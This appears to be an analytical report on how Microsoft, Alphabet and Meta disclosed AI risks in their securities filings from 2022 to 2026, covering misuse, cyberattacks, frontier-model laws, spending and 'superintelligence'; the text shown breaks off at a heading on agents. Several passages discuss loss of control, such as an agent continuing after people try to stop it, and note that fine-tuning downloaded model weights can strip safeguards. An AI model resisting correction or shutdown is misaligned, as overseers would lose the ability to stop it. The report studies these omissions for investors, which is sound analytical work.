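Microsoft goes into much more detail about misuse when it is the target. Its July 2024 and July 2025 filings had one short sentence on the subject, that attackers "may also utilize emerging technologies, such as AI and machine learning". In the July 2026 filing, Microsoft states as fact that attackers use AI to write and refine malicious code, automate their search for targets, find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, and change techniques quickly, which leaves Microsoft less time to respond. It says they also use AI to trick people into giving up passwords, and that AI may help them reconstruct a flaw Microsoft has already patched and exploit it before customers install the fix.

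This is the filing's fullest account of how AI could do harm. It includes a mechanism and the victims (Microsoft, its customers and its partners), and the wording is factual. Microsoft doesn't say whether the attackers use another company's model or one that Microsoft supplies. These are very different risks for an investor, since Microsoft might bear some legal responsibility if it supplied the model.

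Even so, Microsoft states in Item 1C, the cybersecurity section of the same filing, that it doesn't believe cyber threats have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. It also describes at length how a nation-state attacker got into its email accounts and some of its source code from late 2023. An event can therefore be serious enough to disclose in detail without causing material harm to a company of this size, and the same test would apply to an AI incident.

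Microsoft also warns that its own use of AI could create security weaknesses. In July 2024 it said that generative AI in its internal systems might give attackers new methods. By July 2026 the warning covered "copilots, and autonomous or semi-autonomous agents", and other companies' systems as well as its own. The July 2026 filing also warns for the first time that AI-written code "could include errors, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities" that expose Microsoft to attack. Microsoft adds that its products have contained vulnerabilities, but does not attribute any of them to AI.

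Microsoft also warns that AI may develop faster than the security products, controls and industry standards meant to protect it. This is one of the few places where the company presents the pace of AI progress as a safety problem as well as a competitive one.

### Laws on advanced models

In July 2025 and July 2026, Microsoft listed "frontier model safety" among the areas of AI that governments regulate, along with others such as transparency and content provenance (showing where content came from). In July 2026 it added that governments may restrict the development, deployment or availability of advanced models, or cross-border access to them, for reasons of "safety, cybersecurity, or national security".

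A government would impose such limits only if it thought the models could do serious harm. Microsoft therefore acknowledges that others see a severe danger, but it describes the regulation as the risk. The statement is classified with law as what goes wrong, and higher costs and lost business for Microsoft as the harm. The company doesn't write that a frontier model might be unsafe, although it publishes a frontier safety framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities.

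This is a reasonable thing to tell investors, and probably the more likely event. But Microsoft could have added a sentence explaining why governments might act. Without it, a reader who knows nothing about AI could mistake frontier model safety for another compliance topic, like accessibility rules.

### Spending ahead of revenue

Microsoft is much more forthcoming about its costs. In July 2022 it warned about the cost of its cloud services, and by July 2024 it had added AI to that warning. Its July 2026 filing has a separate four-paragraph risk factor on cloud and AI spending.

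Microsoft says it has to build data centres, buy chips and secure electricity years before it knows how much AI its customers will want, so it is investing "in advance of fully developed revenue streams". If customers adopt AI slowly, or move their work to rivals or to their own machines, some of that capacity will stand idle and Microsoft may have to write down its value. If demand is higher than expected, Microsoft can't serve everyone. Competition could push AI prices down while the costs of training and running models stay high. Microsoft also warns that interest rates, credit markets or its own credit rating could limit its ability to fund these investments.

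In Microsoft's earlier filings, electricity appeared only in a list of things a data centre needs. In July 2026, the company devoted a full paragraph to power shortages, slow grid connections and rising electricity prices. It also wrote that it already faces "community opposition, state and local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent", and that opponents in different places increasingly coordinate with each other. The July 2025 risk factors had no equivalent statement about opposition.

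Microsoft says one environmental harm from AI has already begun. It has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and in July 2026 it wrote that AI "has and will likely continue to raise energy use and emissions", which makes its climate goals harder to meet. This is more concrete than anything in its AI risk factor, because Microsoft names the harm, its cause and a published target to measure it against.

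### Dependence on OpenAI

In its July 2022 discussion of business alliances, Microsoft gave only acquisitions as examples: the game companies ZeniMax and Activision Blizzard, and Nuance, which makes speech software. It didn't mention OpenAI there, although their partnership dates from 2019. In July 2023 Microsoft named OpenAI in the AI risk factor, as a "strategic partner" that may develop the AI in its products. In July 2024 and July 2025 it named OpenAI both there and under alliances. The alliances passage also includes a warning, absent in July 2022, that Microsoft has "limited ability to control or influence third parties".

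Microsoft disclosed in its quarterly report for July to September 2024, *Form 10-Q* (2024), that it had committed a total of $13 billion in funding to OpenAI. It uses the equity method for this investment, so it records a share of OpenAI's profits or losses in its own accounts.

In July 2026, Microsoft replaced OpenAI's name with "third parties" in its AI risk factor. It still names OpenAI as a long-term partner where it discusses alliances. The new risk factor on AI spending has a paragraph on dependence that fits OpenAI closely but doesn't name any company. Microsoft writes there that its AI strategy depends partly on companies that supply it with models, and that many of these partners compete with it and some are major Azure customers. If one of them changed its priorities or bought less computing power, Microsoft could lose a supplier and a customer at once.

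Microsoft may have removed OpenAI's name simply because it now offers models from several developers and is building more of its own. But OpenAI now appears in the risk factors only as a business partner, and no longer as a developer of AI that might cause harm. The 2026 filing therefore gives investors slightly less information than the 2025 filing about how much of Microsoft's AI risk comes from OpenAI's models.

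### What managers say about AI costs

In management's discussion (Item 7) in the July 2026 filing, Microsoft writes that cloud and AI infrastructure "will continue to increase our operating costs and may decrease our operating margins". Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, had already fallen to 66% in the year to June 2026, from 69% a year earlier. Management attributes the drop to AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products.

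| Year to June 2026 | Amount or change |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue, whole company | $331.8 billion, up 18% |
| Revenue, Intelligent Cloud (includes Azure) | Up 30% |
| Direct costs, Intelligent Cloud | Up 44% |
| Operating income, Intelligent Cloud | Up 28% |
| Future lease payments | $443.5 billion |
| Purchase commitments, mostly for data centres | $194.1 billion |
| Contracted future revenue from business customers | $678 billion, up 84% |

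The leases cover offices as well as data centres, and the payments are spread over many years. Even so, leases and purchase commitments together total nearly twice Microsoft's annual revenue, so the warning about idle capacity is serious. However, customers have signed contracts for about the same amount of future revenue.

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI also affect its profits, producing a net loss of $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and a net gain of $6.5 billion the following year. The gain came mainly from an accounting adjustment when OpenAI reorganised its ownership. Microsoft now also reports profits without OpenAI's effect, so that investors can see how the rest of the business is doing.

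The passage in Item 7 on "Economic Conditions, Challenges, and Risks" covers competition, AI spending, components, hiring, currencies and trade, but not AI misuse or malfunction. The omission suggests that managers didn't think either hazard met Item 303's "reasonably likely" threshold.

### How close does Microsoft come to loss of control?

Microsoft's risk factor about "catastrophic events" lists earthquakes, extreme weather, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics that could interrupt the company's own operations. The list was the same in 2025 and 2026 and doesn't mention AI, although an AI-assisted cyberattack would fit. Microsoft comes closest to warning of large-scale harm from AI when it says that AI may have broad effects on society, which Alphabet says in similar words.

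Microsoft comes closest to describing loss of control in the sentence about agents, where it writes that people may need to review or otherwise oversee AI systems, including agents that act autonomously. Microsoft mentions autonomy, which makes loss of control possible, and human oversight, the usual safeguard against it. It doesn't say that oversight might not work, that an agent might carry on after somebody tried to stop it, or what would happen if nobody was watching. The sentence may even be mainly about cost, because an agent that needs a person to check its work saves customers less money.

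The "we have experienced" sentence goes further in one respect, because AI that operates against Microsoft's policies is doing something its supplier didn't want. But Microsoft doesn't suggest that anyone has been, or could be, unable to correct or stop it. The sentence would cover a chatbot that insulted a customer until an engineer fixed it, so "malfunction" is the safer label.

Agents also appear in the security passages as something attackers could exploit. If a hacker took over a company's agent, the company would lose control of it, but this is misuse because a person would still be directing the agent.

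In July 2026, Microsoft added the words "or other forms of human oversight" to its sentence about agents, bringing it slightly closer to a warning about control. Oversight can include interrupting an agent during a task as well as reviewing its output afterwards. Microsoft still writes as if people will always be able to interrupt an agent.

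## Alphabet's filings, 2022 to 2026

Alphabet started with one sentence about the challenges AI might raise, added a standalone AI risk factor in January 2024 and has barely changed that factor since. It has written much more about attackers who use AI, laws that regulate AI and the money AI costs. It mentions misuse of its own AI only in general terms, and doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic harm. It discusses the safety of frontier models only as a legal obligation.

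### From one sentence to a standalone AI factor

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (February 2022) has the original sentence about AI at the end of a risk factor on new investments. Alphabet wrote that its newer products, including AI, bring "ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges" that might damage its brands and reduce demand. It didn't name anything that could go wrong with AI or anyone outside the company who could get hurt, so an "ethical" challenge could mean a biased photo-sorting tool or a weapon that picks its own targets.

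In the same filing, Alphabet was already more specific about misuse of its other products. It listed election interference, disinformation and "activities that threaten people's safety on- or off-line" among the things outsiders might do on its platforms, but it did not apply this warning to AI.

Alphabet published its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Alphabet kept the sentence about challenges but added that AI products "require significant investment". It also added a warning that new technologies from competitors "could reduce usage of our products and services". This warning may well be about ChatGPT, although it doesn't mention AI. The *Risk Factors* section has no heading about AI, and its list of laws that could hurt the business doesn't include AI laws.

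Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* of January 2024 is its first annual report with a standalone AI risk factor, though Alphabet may have introduced the factor in a quarterly report a few months earlier. Most of what Alphabet now writes about AI risks dates from that 10-K or the next one.

| Filing | Main additions about AI in the risk factors |
| --- | --- |
| February 2022 | None (one sentence on ethical, legal and other challenges) |
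| February 2023 | The cost of AI products |
| January 2024 | The standalone AI factor, security threats to AI features, abuse by "bad actors", AI laws, possible claims over AI training |
| February 2025 | Attackers' use of AI, leaks of confidential information through AI, rights of publicity |
| February 2026 | Frontier AI laws, protection of minors, leases and excess capacity, AI's energy and water use |

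Alphabet has made only small edits to the factor itself. In February 2025, it added violation of rights of publicity (people's rights over the commercial use of their name or likeness) to the list of problems its AI might cause. In February 2026, it added "minor protection". Lawmakers and courts were paying attention to both subjects, so legal exposure probably explains the additions better than any new finding about the models.

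Another edit slightly narrows the first sentence. Until February 2025, Alphabet attributed the risks to its "evolving AI-related efforts", but a year later it attributed them to its "evolving AI-enabled products and services". "Efforts" would include an unreleased model still being tested, while "products and services" arguably would not. The change may be only stylistic, and the risk factor's heading still covers "development". But a company that wanted to warn investors about dangerous models inside its laboratories would have had a reason to keep "efforts".

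### Misuse of Alphabet's AI

Alphabet first warned of AI misuse in January 2024, when it wrote that using more AI in its products and internal systems "may create new avenues of abuse for bad actors". It repeated the sentence in February 2025. In February 2026, it replaced the sentence with a warning of "new instances of problematic content and increased potential for misuse and abuse".

The new version covers more hazards, including problematic content that AI could produce without anyone intending it, but it no longer mentions bad actors. Microsoft, by contrast, added "malicious actors" to its own misuse warning in July 2026. Neither company gives an example of what a bad actor might do with its models.

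The sentence appears in a risk factor about low-quality content, web spam and content farms (websites that publish large amounts of poor material to rank higher in search results). It directly follows a passage about people who manipulate Alphabet's hosting and advertising systems for profit. In that context, an investor would more naturally take "misuse and abuse" to mean spam and advertising fraud than designing a weapon with Gemini, though the phrase could include both.

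Alphabet has a separate risk factor about abuse of its platforms, which still doesn't mention AI. Its wording is stronger than the AI factor's, because Alphabet states that it has discovered misuse in the past and may have missed other cases. The examples include people using "our systems" in ways that break Alphabet's terms, and Alphabet could reasonably argue that this covers AI. The same words were in the February 2022 filing, before Gemini existed, so investors can't tell from them whether a powerful general-purpose model has made misuse more likely or more harmful.

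### Attacks that use AI

Like Microsoft, Alphabet is more specific about AI misuse when it is the target. In February 2025, it first warned that outsiders could exploit AI to break into its own or other companies' systems. Its example was attackers using AI to impersonate senior managers and trick employees into giving them access. The warning includes a method, a victim and a consequence, which is more than Alphabet provides for any misuse of its own models.

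A year later, Alphabet added that cyberattacks, phishing and other security attacks "increasingly use AI". It stated this as fact, but still described impersonation as something that "may" happen. Alphabet also reported seeing attacks on telecommunications and other critical infrastructure, but didn't link those to AI. It didn't say whether attackers had used Gemini.

Since January 2024, Alphabet has also warned that its AI features "may be susceptible to unanticipated security threats" because its own understanding of AI security, and the market's, is still developing. This is an unusually frank admission that the company is selling a technology before it fully understands how to protect it. The danger it describes comes from attackers, not from anything the AI might do by itself.

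In February 2025 Alphabet began warning investors that people could accidentally disclose confidential information or personal data while using AI. It presented this mainly as a reason for regulators to investigate, and said investigations could harm the business "even if unfounded".

### Agents and driverless cars

In the description of its business in February 2026, Alphabet promotes a product that lets companies "discover, create, share, and run AI agents", but its risk factors (Item 1A) don't mention agents. Microsoft had by then warned investors that people might need to review what agents do.

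Alphabet comes closest to discussing loss of control when it says it may not "identify or resolve all AI-related issues, deficiencies, and failures before they arise". That covers failing to catch faults in advance, but Alphabet doesn't discuss whether people could stop a system once it had started to act against their wishes.

Alphabet also owns Waymo, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars. A crash is the most obvious way for one of Alphabet's AI systems to kill somebody. Yet in its February 2026 risk factors, Alphabet mentions transportation only as an area of heavy investment where it faces strong competition and might not make enough profit. A separate passage on lawsuits covers personal injury, product liability and "health and safety" claims, but doesn't connect them with cars.

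Alphabet's size probably explains much of this omission, since the company earns most of its revenue from advertising and even a serious crash might have little effect on its shares. A crash would also normally be a malfunction, and much smaller than a catastrophe. But if Alphabet leaves out a danger as familiar as a car crash, its failure to mention loss of control is weak evidence that managers considered that risk and dismissed it.

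### Frontier safety as a compliance cost

Alphabet added AI to its list of important laws in January 2024. It cited only a provisional agreement on the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order on developing AI safely. By February 2025 the AI Act was in force, but Alphabet was unsure what the US federal government would do next. It said some states might start regulating how companies develop and deploy models, depending on what the federal government did.

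The February 2026 version is much more detailed. Alphabet says the AI Act includes "transparency, safety, and copyright requirements" for general-purpose AI, where a year earlier it had mentioned only transparency and other, unspecified requirements. It lists six more countries that have passed or are considering AI rules: Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam. It also says US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from model research to automated decisions.

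Alphabet then names two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and says each imposes "safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models". It contrasts these laws with the White House's preference for deregulation, so the risk it describes includes conflicting policies as well as strict ones.

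The risk here is that governments pass laws that hurt Alphabet through fines, compliance costs, less useful products and limits on what it can sell. Some of the wording is factual, because the laws already exist, but the AI entry describes penalties as something that "could" follow.

Alphabet doesn't explain in the filing why legislators thought frontier models needed safety rules, or say that the California law is about catastrophic risks. The passage listing these laws also doesn't mention that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has its own frontier safety framework. Elsewhere in the filing, Alphabet says it aims to build "safe" AI, but it never warns that a frontier model might cause the kind of harm these laws are meant to prevent.

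Alphabet could have added a sentence on the dangers that the frontier laws are supposed to reduce, such as weapons or runaway AI. A list of laws is a more natural place to discuss compliance, but Alphabet does discuss harm to the public elsewhere in the same list. In the entry on content moderation, it warns that some disclosure rules could make it harder for Google Search and YouTube to limit "low-quality, deceptive, or harmful content". Alphabet included that danger because the law might make it worse.

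Microsoft gives less legal detail and doesn't name the two state laws in its risk factors, but it mentions safety, cybersecurity and national security as reasons governments might restrict advanced models.

Alphabet has also become more definite about lawsuits. In January 2024 and February 2025 it wrote that it "may also be subject to claims" over AI training, development and commercialisation. In February 2026 it kept those words but added AI to the list of matters on which it already faces claims, investigations or other proceedings. This is the closest Alphabet comes to Microsoft's "we have experienced", but it is a weaker admission, because someone can sue Alphabet without having been harmed by its AI, and many AI lawsuits are about copyright.

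### Wording shared with Microsoft

Two sentences in Alphabet's AI factor closely resemble passages that Microsoft was using before it rewrote its own factor in July 2026.

| Subject | Alphabet, since January 2024 | Microsoft, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | Some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". | AI may affect society broadly. |
| What might happen | "Unintended consequences, uses, or customization" | Unintended consequences, or customers using or customising AI in unforeseen ways |
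| What it might affect | "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns" | Human rights, privacy, employment and other issues |
| Wording | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |

Microsoft and Alphabet list the same six items in the same order: consequences, uses, customisation, human rights, privacy and employment. Two legal teams working separately would probably not have done this. One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used the same outside lawyers or a common template. Microsoft has had an AI risk factor since 2018, more than five years before Alphabet's first appeared in an annual report, so if one copied the other directly, it was probably Alphabet.

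The shared wording doesn't prove that one company copied the other or that Alphabet's managers never thought about the risks. A legal team could assess a risk carefully and then use a competitor's sentence because it had already withstood scrutiny. Alphabet is responsible for the sentence's accuracy, wherever it came from. But if one company adapted the other's text, the two warnings should be counted more as one opinion than as two independent judgments that AI threatens human rights or jobs.

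Alphabet writes that its AI tools "may negatively affect" human rights, privacy or employment, and then turns to lawsuits and reputation. This is one of the few places where Alphabet describes harm to other people before harm to itself. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote less directly that its AI might be controversial because of its effect on human rights, privacy or employment, which makes the public reaction the problem.

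Between January 2024 and February 2026, Alphabet released several generations of Gemini and began selling agents to businesses, but its description of AI's possible effects on society stayed the same. That description may still cover the risks, since "broad effects on society" could include nearly anything. But investors can't tell from such vague wording whether Alphabet thinks the danger has grown.

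### Competition, leases and excess capacity

Most of Alphabet's newer text about AI concerns commercial risks. Advertising brought in more than 70% of its revenue in 2025, and in February 2026 Alphabet added a paragraph warning that AI is "quickly reshaping" that industry. It also wrote that consumers may change how they find information online, which could make its existing products less useful. Because Alphabet relies on search advertising, such a change could cause it a very large loss even if every AI system worked perfectly.

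Alphabet also rewrote its risk factor on new investments. It changed "ongoing investment" in the heading to "increasing investment" and moved the factor ahead of the one on competition. The new text describes a chain of commitments that could go wrong:

- Alphabet is leasing computing capacity from other operators, which may raise its costs and make its operations more complicated.
- It has signed large, long-term commercial agreements, and the other party, a supplier or Alphabet itself might fail to perform.
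- If that happens, or the industry has a downturn, Alphabet could have "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" and customers who don't pay.

In February 2026 Alphabet also added a separate risk factor on borrowing. It warns that its debts, leases and guarantees could together weaken its finances, and that it might struggle to raise more money on good terms. Like Microsoft, Alphabet also warns about having too little capacity. It writes that shortages of power, water and land increasingly limit its data centres, and that without enough capacity it couldn't train models or serve its cloud customers.

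These passages are far more useful to an investor than the AI risk factor because Alphabet identifies the contracts, explains what could make them unprofitable and describes the losses that would follow. It could have explained in the same way how someone might misuse a model and what that would cost the company.

Alphabet discusses AI's environmental impact in its risk factor on laws and regulations. In February 2026, it wrote that AI's energy and water demands "have made" its efforts to cut emissions "more complex and challenging across every level". Here Alphabet describes a harm that has already occurred and that extends beyond the company, which is rare in its discussion of AI.

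But Alphabet also removed context that would help investors judge the problem. In its February 2025 business description, Alphabet stated a goal of net-zero emissions across its operations and supply chain by 2030, and said it expected its total emissions to rise before they fell. It left this discussion out of the same section in February 2026. In the risk factor, it also changed "goals and initiatives" to "initiatives". Alphabet may still have the goal, but these passages no longer give investors a target for measuring the difficulty. Microsoft kept its target in the risk factors when it made a similar admission.

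### AI in management's discussion

Alphabet describes AI in Item 7 mainly as a source of growth and expense. In discussing trends that managers expect to affect future results, it says people's use of AI products should continue to benefit its revenue. It adds that AI features in search and the cloud may make money differently from its older products, which could change growth and profit margins. It also expects more competition from other AI developers.

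Alphabet is more definite about spending. It says it invested heavily in 2025 and expects to "significantly increase" its investment in servers, network equipment and data centres in 2026. It also expects much higher costs for depreciation, energy, equipment and network capacity, because AI needs more computing power than its older services. It hopes to offset some of these costs with more efficient models and chips.

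Alphabet also discloses that it borrowed money in 2025 and gave financial guarantees to some companies involved in its infrastructure. If one of those companies can't meet its obligations, Alphabet may have to pay. Some of Alphabet's risk from the AI boom therefore comes from other companies' finances as well as from its own data centres.

The trends in Item 7 include regulation, and managers warn of fines and higher compliance costs, but they don't single out the frontier AI laws. The trends don't include misuse, malfunction or loss of control. As with Microsoft, managers probably didn't think these hazards met Item 7's threshold, but that can't explain why they are missing or vague in Item 1A.

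## Meta's filings, 2022 to 2026

Meta tells investors more about misuse of its own AI than Microsoft or Alphabet does, probably because it has released models that anyone can download and change. It has also added the word "superintelligence" to its risk factors, but described almost no new dangers from it. Its standalone AI risk factor contains no warning that people could lose control of an AI system or that AI could cause a catastrophe.

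Meta's AI risk factor was already 21 sentences long in its January 2025 filing, part of its *Annual Report 2024*. Meta repeats its full risk factors in its quarterly reports, and the AI factor had grown to 24 sentences by the first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed in April 2026. Microsoft's latest AI factor has 16 sentences and Alphabet's has five.

Text in the January 2025 version may date from an earlier filing, and text that is new in the April 2026 version may have first appeared in a report between the two, such as the January 2026 filing.

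### What the AI factor covers

The heading begins, "We may not be successful in our artificial intelligence initiatives", and then mentions Meta's business, reputation and financial results. The headings cover the risk that Meta's AI will fail commercially, but not the risk that it will harm people.

Meta names the harms in the second paragraph, where it says its AI efforts "subject us to risks related to" a list of subjects. The list had 12 subjects in January 2025 and 13 in April 2026. Meta adds a few more in the sentences that follow and in a later passage on models it releases to others. The table shows the main ones.

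| Meta's words | In the filings by | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "harmful or illegal content" | January 2025 | Malfunction or misuse |
| "accuracy" | January 2025 | Malfunction |
| "misinformation and deepfakes (including related to elections)" | January 2025 | Malfunction or misuse |
| "bias, discrimination, toxicity" | January 2025 | Malfunction |
| "intellectual property infringement or misappropriation" | January 2025 | Law |
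| "cybersecurity attacks including spear phishing attacks" | January 2025 | Misuse |
| "activities that threaten people's safety or well-being on- or offline" | January 2025 | Not specified |
| "products liability" | April 2026 | Law |
| "including with respect to younger users" | April 2026 | Not specified |
| "other societal harms" | April 2026 | Not specified |

Meta lists many AI risks but explains very little about them. For example, the main list includes the single word "cybersecurity", which could refer to thieves stealing Meta's models, criminals using them to attack somebody else, or a chatbot leaking a password. The list also mixes problems, such as bias, with areas of law, such as consumer protection.

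The phrase "subject us to risks" can be true whether or not anything has gone wrong yet, so a shareholder would find it harder to attack than a "could" that describes something that has already happened. Meta has reason to be careful after the SEC's case over its wording about user data. But investors can't tell from the phrase whether Meta's AI has already defamed someone or given dangerous advice.

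Meta is more candid about its social networks than about AI. In the same two filings, it writes that its handling of political speech, hate speech and other content, along with "user well-being issues", has eroded confidence in its brands. In the AI risk factor, it describes only its spending and, by April 2026, official scrutiny as having already happened.

Meta's AI risk factor does not mention human rights or employment, both of which Microsoft and Alphabet mention. Its closest reference to jobs is "negative consumer perceptions as to automation and AI", which concerns public opinion of automation rather than its effect on workers.

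### Chatbots and younger users

The clearest change between January 2025 and April 2026 concerns children and teenagers. Meta had already warned of activities that threaten people's safety or well-being, and it extended the warning to "younger users". It also disclosed that it had faced scrutiny over AI and AI chatbots, including "inquiries and investigations" by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), members of Congress and state attorneys general.

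Meta says it has already experienced this scrutiny, but it doesn't explain what the investigators suspect or say whether a chatbot has harmed a child. It identifies who might get hurt but doesn't explain how. Microsoft's July 2026 warning about AI companions is more informative on this point because it includes a mechanism, users coming to depend on the companion.

Over the same period, Meta added "products liability", the branch of law under which people sue over defective or dangerous products, to the factor's list of risks and its list of laws that authorities are applying to AI. Elsewhere in the April 2026 report, Meta wrote that juries had "returned liability verdicts" against it in two trials about young people, with more trials to come. Meta doesn't connect those cases with AI, but they would give its lawyers an obvious reason to consider similar claims over AI products that teenagers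 use for hours a day.

Alphabet and Microsoft also added warnings about minors in 2026, which suggests that all three companies were responding to the same lawsuits and political pressure.

### Regulation

Meta writes that authorities are applying existing laws to AI, including those on privacy, content moderation and export controls, and that governments are also writing new laws specifically for AI. It says that it may not be able to predict either development, and that it may have to change what it offers in some countries if the rules differ.

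Meta says it is uncertain how laws on "intermediary liability" will apply to content generated by AI. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The law matters more to Meta than to most companies because Meta built its business on other people's posts. When Meta's own chatbot writes something defamatory, Meta looks more like the author than the host, and a court could decide that the protection doesn't apply. Meta would then face a kind of liability it has mostly avoided.

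By April 2026 Meta had made the legal wording slightly more urgent. It changed "review" by government agencies to "review and investigation", and regulatory "scrutiny" to "scrutiny and enforcement". It also added consumer protection to the list of laws that authorities are applying to AI, which already included products liability.

The only AI statute Meta names in the AI factor is the European Union's AI Act. Meta doesn't mention the California and New York laws on frontier models that Alphabet named two months earlier, so the factor doesn't present frontier safety even as a compliance cost. In the competition factor of its April 2026 report, Meta does write that it competes with other companies in "the development of frontier AI models". The equivalent passage in January 2025 had no such statement.

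### Models that anyone can download

Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models for download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where Meta can't see their requests, cut off their access or make them install a fix. They can also train the model further, which can remove its safeguards.

In both its January 2025 and April 2026 filings, Meta devotes five sentences of its AI risk factor to the risks of licensing AI technology to others. It says it may lack "insight into, or control over" what they do with the technology. They might spread illegal, defamatory or harmful content, infringe intellectual property, further discrimination, violate people's privacy, threaten their safety or carry out cyberattacks, including spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim). Meta says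 it may use technical measures and licence terms to prevent this but can't guarantee that they will work.

The last item on Meta's list of improper purposes is "to develop competing technologies", which appears in the same sentence as threats to people's lives. Grouping them makes some sense from the shareholders' point of view, since either could cost Meta money.

Although Meta uses the word "control", this is a warning about misuse. Meta may be unable to control the conduct of other people, and the AI does harm because its user wants it to. In a loss of control, the people running the model would try to correct or stop it and fail.

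Releasing weights could still make a loss of control harder to deal with. If a downloaded model started acting against its operators' wishes, Meta could not switch off the copies and might not know how many existed. Nothing in the passage suggests that Meta had this in mind. All its examples involve third parties who act carelessly or with bad intent, which fits a habit Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noticed of attributing harm to third parties.

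Even so, the passage is better than anything Microsoft or Alphabet has written about misuse of its own models. Alphabet gives no example of what a bad actor might do with Gemini, and Microsoft removed its examples in July 2026. Meta explains why it can't prevent misuse, lists what people might do and says its safeguards may fail. It also named a specific kind of cyberattack as a possible use of its own technology, which was unusual.

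Spear phishing is a modest example, though, because it mostly takes fluent writing and some facts about the victim, and even fairly weak language models can help with it. Meta doesn't mention in the passage a much more dangerous use of AI that Microsoft describes, in which attackers find and exploit unknown software flaws.

The phrase about activities that threaten people's safety looks like standard social media language that Meta applied to AI. Alphabet used almost the same words in February 2022 about people misusing its online platforms. So although the phrase is broad enough to include building a weapon, it is weak evidence that Meta was thinking about anything worse than what already happens on social networks.

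### Did the warning follow Meta's release policy?

In early 2024 Meta was firmly committed to open release. On the company's February 2024 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, gave mostly commercial reasons. He said that if other companies built on Llama, Meta could more easily bring new improvements into its own products. He also said that researchers like working on open systems, which helps Meta hire them. He described releasing general infrastructure as a long-standing strategy and expected it to continue.

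By its July 2026 earnings call, Meta was offering a newer model, Muse Spark 1.1, through a public API, which lets outside developers send requests to a model on Meta's servers. If an API is the only way to use a model, the company that made it keeps the weights, can look for suspicious requests and can block the people who send them. The company therefore has considerably more insight into and control over the model's use than it has with a downloaded model.

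Meta hardly changed the passage between January 2025 and April 2026. It expanded "other activities that threaten people's safety" to "other societal harms, including activities that threaten people's safety". Both versions refer to "open source, commercial, and non-commercial license agreements" without separating models that people can download from models that stay on Meta's servers. An investor can't tell from this how much of Meta's AI is outside the company's control. The April report came before the July call, so timing may explain part of the mismatch between them.

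The warning would remain true even if Meta never released another model's weights, because it can't recall the copies of Llama that people already have. Meta would still be exposed to misuse of those copies, and better safeguards on new models wouldn't change that. Meta could have told investors this, but the passage covers only technology that it makes available now.

### "Superintelligence" in the results and in the risk factors

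Zuckerberg regularly uses the phrase "personal superintelligence" when he reports Meta's results. In July 2025, he said he was "excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". In January 2026, he looked forward to advancing it during the year, and in April he said Meta was "on track to deliver" it to billions of people. In October, he reported "major milestones" towards it.

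Meta's risk factor on AI did not mention "superintelligence" in January 2025. By April 2026 Meta used the word there twice, first to describe what it is investing in and then to say which of its efforts carry risk, "particularly those related to generative AI and superintelligence". Meta also added superintelligence to a risk factor about its brands, as one of the topics on which it expects scrutiny from the media, legislators and regulators.

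Meta lists the same risks for superintelligence that it already listed for generative AI, with products liability added. "Superintelligence" generally means AI that is far better than humans at almost everything. Deepfakes, toxicity and export controls, which are all on Meta's list, are unlikely to be the main problems with such a system.

Zuckerberg may mean something much milder. He counted the launch of Muse, a personal assistant, among the October milestones, which suggests that "personal superintelligence" is partly a name for a very good consumer product. Meta doesn't define "superintelligence" in the AI risk factor, so investors have to guess. The familiar list of harms is reasonable if the word is a marketing term. But if Meta means it literally, it has told investors that it is building something more capable than people without mentioning the most obvious question, whether people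 could still control it.

Legal protection probably explains why the word "superintelligence" is in Meta's risk factors. A claim that Meta is "on track to deliver" superintelligence is the kind of forecast that the safe harbor covers. The April 2026 results refer readers to the "Risk Factors" in Meta's latest 10-K for a fuller account of what could make its predictions wrong. A shareholder who sued over the superintelligence forecast would have a better case if the risk factors had never mentioned the subject. For this purpose, Meta needs to warn that it might fail to build superintelligence or to make money from it, and has less need to warn about what would happen if it succeeded.

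On the October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said some people expect superintelligence within a few years and others in "five, seven years or longer", according to Statementdog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript with a Chinese translation. He wanted to build computing capacity early so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases", in which superintelligence arrives soonest. The danger he described was that it might arrive before Meta had enough computing capacity to take advantage of it.

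This timing makes it harder for Meta to justify leaving loss of control out of its filings on the grounds that the risk is too remote to interest a reasonable investor. The company is spending heavily now in case superintelligence arrives within a few years. Meta could still defend the omission if it believes that superintelligence may be near without being hard to control, but it hasn't told investors that it believes this.

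In its April 2026 AI risk factor, Meta reused language it had written about the metaverse, its earlier plan for an immersive internet. In January 2025, Meta wrote that "the metaverse may not develop in accordance with our expectations" in its risk factor on Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses. By April 2026, it had copied the sentence into the AI factor as "AI may not develop in accordance with our expectations", which could sound like a warning about control to readers who don't know its origin. Meta also copied the next sentence, about changing its product plans, and the closing statement that its strategy may not succeed "in the foreseeable future, or at all".

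The three sentences account for most of the factor's growth. They are about the risk that an expensive technology might disappoint, which Meta knows well. It reports in the same filing that Reality Labs reduced its 2025 operating profit by about $19 billion. The borrowed wording is a sensible warning to shareholders, but it presents AI, like the metaverse, as something that could go wrong mainly by not working or not selling.

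Meta also has a risk factor about "catastrophic events and crises". The April 2026 version lists pandemics, earthquakes, terrorism, geopolitical conflict and cyberattacks, among other events, but not AI. It is mostly about how such events could disrupt Meta's own business. Meta has published a frontier safety framework but doesn't mention it in its AI risk factor.

### Agents that act for their users

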